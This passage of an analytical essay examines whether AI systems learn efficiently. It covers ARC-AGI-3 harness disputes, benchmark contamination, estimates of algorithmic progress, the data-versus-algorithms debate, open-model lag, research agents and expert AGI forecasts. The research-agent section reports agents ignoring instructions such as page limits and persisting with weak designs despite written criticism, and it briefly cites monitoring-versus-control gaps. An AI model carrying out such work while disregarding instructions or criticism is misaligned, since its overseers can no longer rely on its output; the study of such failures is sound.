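| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 95.0% | 99.9% |
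| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100%, harness not stated |

The figures for Opus 5 come from *Claude Opus 5* (2026), for which ARC Prize used a higher reasoning setting on the puzzles than on the games. The 0.50% isn't strictly comparable with later scores either, because ARC Prize reworded its prompt in mid-2026 to encourage models to carry notes forward and didn't retest the earlier models. But the new wording can hardly explain most of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%.

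### The dispute over the harness

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. In ARC-AGI-3, it sends the model each new screen, carries out the model's chosen move and determines how much of the earlier game the model can still see. A model with fixed weights can learn a game only from what remains in its context, so it loses what it has learned if the harness deletes that context.

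OpenAI looked into this after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the limit left room for about 40 screens at most.

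The researchers replayed the public games with two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the improvement is plausible, because a player that had to work out the game again on every turn would do badly.

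According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup, without any company's special features, to keep comparisons fair. In September it nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra with and without such features, and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations.

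The harness affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 percentage points above its best score on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this comparison and corrects a popular claim that OpenAI's models had gone from 7.8% to 99.9%. Those two figures come from different harnesses, and on the Standard harness the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

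The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human players could remember their thoughts from earlier moves. Its two settings are also general-purpose and contain no advice about the games. ARC Prize's original objection was to harnesses tuned to particular games. One such harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

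Burnell and colleagues propose testing a model together with its tools. They accept that its apparent intelligence will then vary with its harness, and compare this to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. But they note that outsiders often can't separate a system's parts.

The Standard harness may also test a form of self-monitoring. Astra had to judge which parts of its current reasoning it would need later, and poor choices could explain part of the 37-point difference between its best scores. Alternatively, the notes may have held too little to describe a complicated game. Astra's scores are consistent with both explanations.

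Near-perfect scores have since become common among the leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46% in October, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72% in November. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, results may come from either harness, and the summary table doesn't identify which one produced each score. The table lists GPT-6's Provider Adapter score, so the later scores shouldn't be compared with 62.7%.

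### Fast learning or practice on similar games

The best evidence that models learn these games quickly is how few actions they take. On the Provider Adapter, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game, although ARC Prize had expected them to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. Astra kept notes on positions, rules and plans in a shorthand it made up as it played, as one would expect of a system that was building up a description of the game.

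That result also illustrates the difference between sample efficiency and compute efficiency. Astra needed less experience of each game than a person did, but its run cost about $17,300 for 55 games, or $315 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted.

Matching the average person in an unfamiliar game is also only a moderately demanding standard. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The semi-private games are harder, so even Astra's 62.7% was probably better than the average person would have done.

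But the games may have been more familiar to the models than intended. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could prepare a model for the older puzzles without seeing the private ones. The model generates puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on those that pass. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most rules a human designer would think of. The model would then need to learn much less from the examples in the test.

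ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC uses these colours for those digits, but the prompt contained only the digits and didn't mention ARC. The model's training data must have included ARC material. That doesn't establish how much of its score came from practice, since the model may also have the general ability to solve such tasks.

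Some models also score much higher on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles than on ARC-AGI-3's games, which suggests that developers have trained them for the puzzles. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Developers have had examples of the puzzle format since 2019 but of the games for only about a year, so they have had much longer to train for the puzzles. But the games also require exploration and memory over many moves, which would make them harder for these models even if developers had trained for neither test.

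To make practice less useful for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize published only 25 games, which are easier than the private ones and share few mechanics with them. A developer could still generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, and no one could tell from the score alone. Like an experienced gamer, the model would still have to discover the rules of each new game from a few moves, but its speed at doing so might not carry over to tasks that don't resemble games.

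*ARC-AGI-3* argues more broadly that models reason well only in fields where they have enough background knowledge and where their answers could be checked exactly during training, while human reasoning has no such limit. The claim about humans seems too strong, given how much Dubey and colleagues slowed people down by removing familiar visual cues from a simple game.

### Seeing shapes in a list of digits

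Another possible explanation for the low scores was that the puzzles favour anyone who can see. In the example above, the two 7s touch, but in text the second comes three digits after the first. On a screen 64 cells wide, it would come 64 digits after. A person immediately sees a vertical bar, while a language model has to work out from the positions of the digits that the cells form an object.

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treats each of the original puzzles as an image to turn into another image. Its network, which was designed for vision and had no training in language, solved more than half of them. If suitable assumptions about images help that much, a language model's low score may reflect difficulty processing shapes more than slow learning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* makes a similar claim about the games in its subtitle, that they depend on perception rather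 than planning.

The Duke experiment counts against difficulty with vision as a full explanation. Its harness still gave Opus 4.6 the screens as text, yet on one game the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1%. In that game at least, the model could read the grid well enough and had been failing for some other reason. Difficulty with vision is also no reason to discount the recent successes, because a model that quickly learns a visual game from digits has, if anything, overcome a handicap that human players didn't have.

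### The argument from poor ARC scores

In August 2025, Second Thoughts gave poor scores on these puzzles as its reason for suspecting that examples in a prompt only remind a model of its training. The puzzles consist of little besides examples, so a model that learned efficiently from examples should have been able to solve them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey published in March 2026, similarly concluded from an early trial of ARC-AGI-3 that AI systems lacked the capacity for independent learning that is central to human intelligence. The best AI system in the trial had scored 12.58%, while most human players had succeeded.

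Both arguments relied on low scores, but the leading models now score 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so these benchmarks no longer show that models fail to learn from a prompt. The weaker suggestion, that examples work by helping a model recall something from training, could still be true for the puzzles, because models may have trained on so many that few rules are new to them. It is harder to defend for the games, because even a well-trained model has to find out what each key does in a particular game and can't recall that from training.

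The improvement also bears on whether ordinary engineering can produce fast learning. Developers reached these scores with more reinforcement learning, more computation when the model runs and better handling of context, which all count here as ordinary engineering. As far as is known, they didn't need a new principle of learning, although companies don't publish everything they do.

It is less clear how far the ability extends. Second Thoughts lists four examples of efficient human learning and asks whether they are the same skill: learning to drive in a few dozen hours, solving an ARC puzzle, settling into a new job and spotting the trick in a hard mathematical problem. If they are, the ARC scores suggest progress on all four. If not, a model might master new games in minutes and still need a huge number of examples to learn a trade. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and notes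 that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

### Learning that has to last

Remembering the first level of an ARC-AGI-3 game helps a player on the fifth, but people usually finish a game in about eight minutes. The scoring doesn't require a model to remember one game when it starts the next, so a model could score 100% with no capacity for continual learning.

Second Thoughts compares a model at work to a person in the first hour of a new job, who has to look everything up and deliberate over every small step. The person gradually stops needing to, but the model doesn't. The essay also explains why dividing a long project into short tasks doesn't solve this. A programmer who finishes one part has usually learned something about the rest, and these small lessons may eventually lead her to change the whole plan. The lessons don't accumulate if a separate agent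 does each part and its memory is then wiped.

Tests of lasting memory have to distinguish this kind of learning from good record-keeping, which would be enough to pass the tasks Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

A stricter test could use a firm with unusual accounting rules that nobody has written down. On Monday, the system handles 20 of the firm's cases and receives corrections. On Friday, in a new session, it handles cases that combine the rules in ways it hasn't seen. The experimenter would compare its score with those of two copies of the same system, one that skipped Monday and one that has Monday's full record in its prompt. Beating the first copy would show that the system had retained something useful, while beating the second would be stronger evidence of continual learning, because the system would have gained something it couldn't get by rereading the record. The experimenter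 would also need to repeat some older tasks to check whether learning the firm's rules had made the system worse at them.

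## The record of algorithmic progress and of AI systems at work

Developers need less computation each year to train a model of a given ability. This is called algorithmic progress, and it can look like evidence that AI systems are becoming more efficient learners. Researchers usually can't observe it directly, so they estimate how much of the improvement in past models is explained by extra computation and attribute the rest to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth that more labour and capital can't explain.

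### Estimating a year's progress

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then looked at families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Within a family, differences in capability should come from computation alone, so they fitted a line:

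C = k × ln F + b

- C is the model's capability, and F is the computation used to train it.
- k sets how much capability rises with computation. It averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models.
- b stands for everything else, including the quality of the algorithms and the data.

Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same gain through computation alone would require multiplying F by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. By this estimate, a developer can match a leading model from a year earlier with about a sixth of the computation.

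The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on k. The first two generations of Llama give factors of about 5 and 4 a year, but Llama 3.1, in which extra computation seemed to help less, gives about 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

An earlier, widely cited estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is a factor of 3 per year. It covers only the pretraining of models released between 2012 and 2023.

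The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit group that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in 2025. The paper measures how quickly the computation needed to match a given capability falls after the first model reaches it. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with about a tenth of the computation. At that pace, the computation needed would fall about 40-fold in a year. Across many levels of capability, the median reduction was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

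Catching up is easier than going first because followers know the goal is possible and can train on the leading model's answers. The method is also sensitive to individual models. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less computation, though nobody had improved the algorithms that much in a week. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* left out Grok 3 and one large Llama model after a critic raised this problem in the discussion. Its higher estimate fell to 44× per year, while the median stayed at 16×. Newer models also reason for longer before answering, so running them may use up some of the computation saved in training.

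Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reviewed these and other estimates. Its review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly saving in computation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, mostly pretraining | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
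| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI | All training, as a best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are so wide that the exact figures mean little, but the estimates agree that computation goes several times further each year.

### Compute savings and sample efficiency

All these figures measure compute efficiency, not sample efficiency. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, for example, the best use of a given compute budget is to train a smaller model on more text than an earlier scaling law implied. The change counts as algorithmic progress even though it made models use more data.

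Epoch AI describes a statistical analysis of past language models which found that most of the savings came from needing less data rather than fewer weights. But the uncertainty was very large, and small changes to the analysis sometimes reversed the result.

Much of the measured progress may also come from growing computing budgets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that earlier research had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed innovations from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most innovations reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9. Even after including innovations they hadn't tested, they could explain less than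 a 100-fold gain for small models.

The gains were larger at larger scales. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, replaced an older type called LSTMs, which read text in order and carry forward a running summary. A transformer needed about 8 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extending these trends to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule for a factor of 3.7, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else.

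If this is right, developers got much of the yearly gain by applying the same two ideas with more and more compute. But the largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI notes that the projection extends to compute budgets about 100,000 times larger than those tested. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for such scale effects in historical data and judged them negligible.

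The disagreement matters for the plan to automate AI research and have the automated researchers improve sample efficiency, because forecasters use past algorithmic progress to estimate how quickly such researchers could improve AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough computing power to use them. In that case, even a sudden leap in algorithms wouldn't raise capabilities very far until developers had more computing power.

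### Better data or better learning

Better data also accounts for some of the progress that computation can't explain. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that few purely algorithmic changes of the previous three years had a massive effect. His main exceptions are reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and the training stage just before it, and he says both depend vitally on their datasets.

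Patel doubts that models' sample efficiency, or how much they learn from each example, has improved much in recent years. He thinks developers have mainly given them more and better data. If he is right, falling training costs don't show that models have become better learners, because better data can also lower those costs.

Patel followed this up with an experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. It takes one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trains small models on different combinations of recipe and text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. The collections range from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to a much larger set that a program filtered to remove unhelpful pages. The experiment tests the models on ten fairly easy tasks,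 mostly multiple-choice.

Replacing the oldest text with the newest cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and replacing the oldest recipe with the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both improved efficiency by an average factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 44, so this is another case in which improvements saved less in combination than their separate effects suggested.

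The result supports Patel's claim for small models, but there are good reasons to doubt that it holds for large ones. The experiment's largest training run used about 380,000 times less computation than Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from 2025. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful filtering may help them more than large ones. Many improvements to training recipes matter mainly because they stop very large training runs from failing, which a small experiment can't show. The experiment also leaves out reinforcement learning, the source of many recent gains.

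Gundlach and colleagues had estimated that better data contributed at most a factor of three. In *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*, a commenter suggests that the difference arises because the 22,000-fold figure is based on how well models predict text, whereas better data may do more for their performance on practical tasks.

As evidence on the other side, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists techniques that developers have published, including a training method called Muon that it credits with a twofold saving. It also claims a saving of more than 10 times on one benchmark without using text written by other models, though part of that saving could still come from better selection of human text.

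Some advances hardly appear in these measurements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a series of changes that made long contexts practical. The original transformer could handle a long text in principle, but needed so much memory that the processors would have sat mostly idle. These changes let a model work with far more new material in its prompt, which matters for in-context learning, but they don't necessarily reduce the resources needed to reach an old benchmark score.

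Patel's claim also depends on what counts as data. He describes reinforcement learning as a way of generating data, but it is also an algorithm. If every method that changes what a model trains on counts as data, the claim that data drives progress is true almost by definition.

According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came from later training and from more computation for reinforcement learning, so more web text can't explain them. New practice tasks, better training methods and the extra computation may all have contributed, but the model's history doesn't show how much each did.

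### The market for expert examples

Developers spend large sums on examples and tasks written by specialists. Epoch AI reports revenue of more than $1 billion for Surge AI, which supplies such material, and says OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, including environments for reinforcement learning. Patel puts the industry's revenue at billions of dollars a year and expects it to reach tens of billions soon. These figures are rough and second-hand, but similar in scale.

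The work is often very specific. Patel cites advertisements from Surge and a similar company, Mercor, for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, draft realistic securities filings or write market research in the style of a consultant. He says each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, who write model answers and marking schemes and explain their reasoning.

This spending shows that developers think they need the material, but it doesn't show how much of their progress comes from it. The same companies also spend heavily on computers and researchers. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests comparing the three kinds of spending to estimate what data is worth to developers.

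Buying expert examples doesn't prove that models learn slowly, either. Much professional knowledge never appears in public text, so any learner would need someone to supply it. A trainee lawyer, for example, learns from drafts that her colleagues show her. The number of experts is stronger evidence for Patel's view, since the trainee doesn't need hundreds of colleagues to learn to write a filing. But developers want a model to handle every kind of filing for every kind of client, which no trainee has to do.

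### What the lag of open models shows

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, while the developers of closed models keep theirs private. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from its earlier figure of three. Patel thinks data explains why the gap is so small. Developers can train a model on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation, but they can't see the settings and training tricks used to make the closed model. He argues that catching up would be harder if those tricks drove progress.

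The size of the gap depends on the test:

- On a different general index, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of 6 to 7 months for cyber skills and about 7 months for reasoning about the assembly of IKEA furniture.
- *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Part of that difference may arise because testers run open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse.

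Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, adds that standard comparisons test models on coding tasks with a simple set-up instead of the coding tools they trained with, so the results may not reflect the gap in everyday use.

Even if the four-month figure is accurate, Patel's inference is weak, because distillation copies the results of better algorithms as well as those of better data. Suppose a company invents an efficient learning method and uses it to train a model that is excellent at chemistry. A rival could train on the model's answers to chemistry questions and acquire much of its skill without learning the method. The ease of copying an ability is therefore weak evidence of how it was first developed. In an older case of distillation, Epoch AI notes that a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3% as much computation to train.

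Open developers can also learn tricks from the many techniques that are public, and they can see from a rival's success which approaches are worth pursuing. The short lag shows that abilities spread quickly, and is compatible with progress from data, algorithms or both.

### Agents doing research

Evidence about self-monitoring comes from agents that work for days without a person checking each step. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. One question was about the personas language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

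Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and additional money for computing. The agents did all the engineering, which included reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents did this work even though their training was less sample-efficient than human learning, which counts against the view that such work needs human-like sample efficiency.

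The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents began with reasonable ideas, often similar to those in the original papers, but abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and both of their papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

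The agents did catch some mistakes. One agent rechecked the statistics and found an error after a repeated experiment seemed to overturn its conclusion. The other ran a comparison that contradicted its paper's main claim. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either had hidden or misrepresented results, and both gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

The agents did much worse when the whole plan was at fault. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished draft, never recommended accepting either paper. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, for instance that one agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but kept the weak design. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools. This resembles the gap between monitoring and control seen in laboratory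 tests, except that here the agents had the criticism in writing.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways. The AI reviewer may also have been less perceptive than it looks, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

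OpenAI's experience also suggests that agents still need supervision on long tasks. According to Help Net Security's account of a report the company published in September 2026, people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. That figure leaves out tasks that failed even with help. But an intervention would be evidence of poor self-monitoring only if it corrected an error the agent had missed, and some may instead have supplied a fact the agent couldn't have known or granted permission.

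Agents do better when a program can score their work. Kirgis and colleagues cite a project in which agents beat the human speed record for training a small language model. The agents could tell from the training time whether a change had worked, so they didn't have to rely on their own judgment.

Some automated systems have also had papers accepted after ordinary peer review, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its system to a conference workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Reviewers often disagree, however. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

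### Several causes of the same failure

Suppose an agent tests an idea on 50 examples, gets a disappointing result and gives up, when a competent researcher would have collected 5,000. Any of three causes could lead it to write the same weak paper. It may not have noticed that the test was too small, which would be poor self-monitoring. It may not know how much evidence the field expects, in which case it could monitor its own thinking perfectly and still stop too soon. Or its training may have rewarded finishing tasks so consistently that it finishes even when it has reason to start again.

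The written reviews make it unlikely that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study overlooked every flaw. But the agents may still have lacked knowledge. The reviews listed the most serious objections alongside many minor ones, as an agent might if it didn't know which mattered most. An agent that breaks the page limit after several days may also have lost track of the instruction, which would be a failure of memory rather than judgment. The researchers disagree about whether the failures come from a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a tendency to get locked into an early belief.

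Slow learning could also produce these failures. A model can practise programming on millions of tasks that a computer marks, but an expert may need days to judge a research project, so there are far fewer examples of research to learn from. A more sample-efficient model might learn good research judgment from those few examples. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could instead train this judgment by reinforcement learning if they had a reliable automatic judge of research.

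## What surveyed experts and leading researchers say is still missing

In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*).

The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds worked mainly at universities, 19% worked in company research, and a fifth were students, so probably few had helped train the leading models. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. For example, slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body. The 76% figure may therefore reflect the views of a smaller group with a particular interest in AGI.

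"Scaling up" also excludes some ordinary engineering, such as better training methods, so someone who expected those methods to produce AGI within ten years could still have answered "very unlikely". AAAI published the answers in March 2025, before any model did well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so the same people might answer differently today.

One of the survey's questions concerned symbolic techniques, rather than efficient learning or introspection. These techniques use explicit rules and logic instead of learned weights. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic. The panel of 24 researchers behind the report also identified gaps. The Decoder's summary of them includes long-term planning, continual learning, memory for past events, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical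 world, but doesn't mention self-monitoring.

### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

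The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, someone who held exactly the median expert's views would give AGI a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. They would not consider AGI more likely than not until the late 2050s.

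The wording of a survey question can change experts' forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

Forecasts of a panel's answers can also be confused with forecasts of progress itself. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panelists would later choose each of three descriptions of progress by 2030. A forecaster who is sure that 30% of them will choose "rapid progress" needn't think that rapid progress has a 30% chance of happening. According to updates in its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report because of an error involving this kind of question.

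The experts' forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low. In a late 2025 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert substantially underestimates progress, and it had earlier found the same for three other benchmarks.

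The programming test had only 15 problems, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four leading models had previously solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems.

The 2026 panel may have made a similar mistake in forecasting results from METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time the task takes a human. At an 80% success rate, the figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

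An expert could underestimate models' scores on these benchmarks and still be right about when AGI will arrive, if models lack something the benchmarks don't test.

The date someone predicts for AGI also doesn't show what they think is missing. One person might choose 2050 because she thinks AGI needs an undiscovered learning method, and another because he thinks existing methods will work but companies will take that long to build enough computers. The institute asked its panel what might enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary doesn't give the answers.

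Individual forecasters also change their dates often. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, only one forecaster it follows moved his date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

### What individual researchers say is missing

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the main missing ingredient is a world model. He left Meta to build such models at his own company, AMI Labs, and calls language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

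Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes his design, which compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and makes predictions about that summary instead of every word or pixel. If a ball rolls behind a sofa, for instance, the system should predict that it will come out the other side, but needn't predict the exact pattern of light on the wall. A robot using one version learned to move previously unseen objects on command.

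Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student think the world is so much more complicated than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations will need constant updating, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. If they are right, AI systems will always need continual learning, no matter how much training they get before release. Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning damages old knowledge, is "totally curable" with a method they have developed.

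Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this problem to how the brain stores memories. The hippocampus quickly records new experiences in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes slowly, more like an artificial network. Language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI to need new ideas but thinks large models will be a key part of it. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he disagreed with LeCun's view that such models are a dead end. He also thinks AGI is possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. His colleague Oriol Vinyals is impressed by today's models but says they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

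Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic seem to disagree, but their statements may be compatible. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Altman's prediction of a new architecture that would improve on transformers as much as they improved on LSTMs. Amodei said in March 2026 that he didn't see a wall. Dubach takes this to refer to reinforcement learning and extra computation at the time of use, not to pretraining.

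The table compares these views with those of writers who have published their own lists.

| Person | What is missing | Can present methods supply it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | World models | No, not "just by scaling LLMs" | Transformer |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | Continual learning | No, it's "back to the age of research" | Transformer, Transformer |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Continual learning, better memory, efficient use of context, long-term planning | Probably not, and AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs" | Kantrowitz |
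| Oriol Vinyals, Google DeepMind | Learning from experience, making real breakthroughs | Reasoning is already becoming more general | The Decoder |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Another new architecture" | Not the transformer alone | Dubach |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Continual learning | Probably, since it is "not as difficult as it seems" | Transformer |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | Continual learning | Expects a satisfying solution in 2026 | Transformer |
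| Rich Sutton, Oak Lab | Continual learning from an agent's own experience | No, language models are about a quarter of intelligence | Sequoia Capital |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Continual learning, sample efficiency | Not by scaling | His essays |
| Steven Byrnes | A learning algorithm like the brain's | No | His essays |
| Yarrow Bouchard | Hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation, reliability | No | A forum post |
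| Vladimir Nesov | Sample efficiency, continual learning | Scale may make up for the lack | A forum comment |

Ten of the 12 mention continual learning or something close to it. That count probably overstates the agreement, because some of the quotations come from articles about continual learning. Three mention sample efficiency or data efficiency by name, and two mention planning.

The claim that efficient training algorithms are missing has prominent supporters in this group, but no one in it mentions introspection. The most closely related requirements they name are Bouchard's reliability, which a system could improve by catching its own errors, and Hassabis's long-term planning, which includes noticing when a plan has failed. Some may have left introspection out because interview answers are short, or because they think self-monitoring will come with better planning or that models already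 have enough of it.

Many of them also have money at stake. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei run companies that sell large models, while LeCun, Sutskever and Sutton have companies pursuing other approaches. Sutskever's company reached a valuation of $32 billion with about 20 employees and no revenue.

### One gap, several forecasts

Byrnes and Bouchard both think that language models lack something essential and that scaling won't provide it, but they draw very different conclusions.

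In *Foom and doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that researchers will eventually find a fairly simple learning algorithm at the core of intelligence, and that a human-level system based on it could run on a single gaming graphics card. He thinks the algorithm would be nearly capable of superintelligence by the time it became useful at all. If he is right, the algorithm could take a long time to find, but once somebody found it, there would be little warning before superintelligence.

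Byrnes's hardware forecast is bold. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, and storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take more than 3,000 such cards. The forecast can therefore be right only if an AI system can do without most of that detail.

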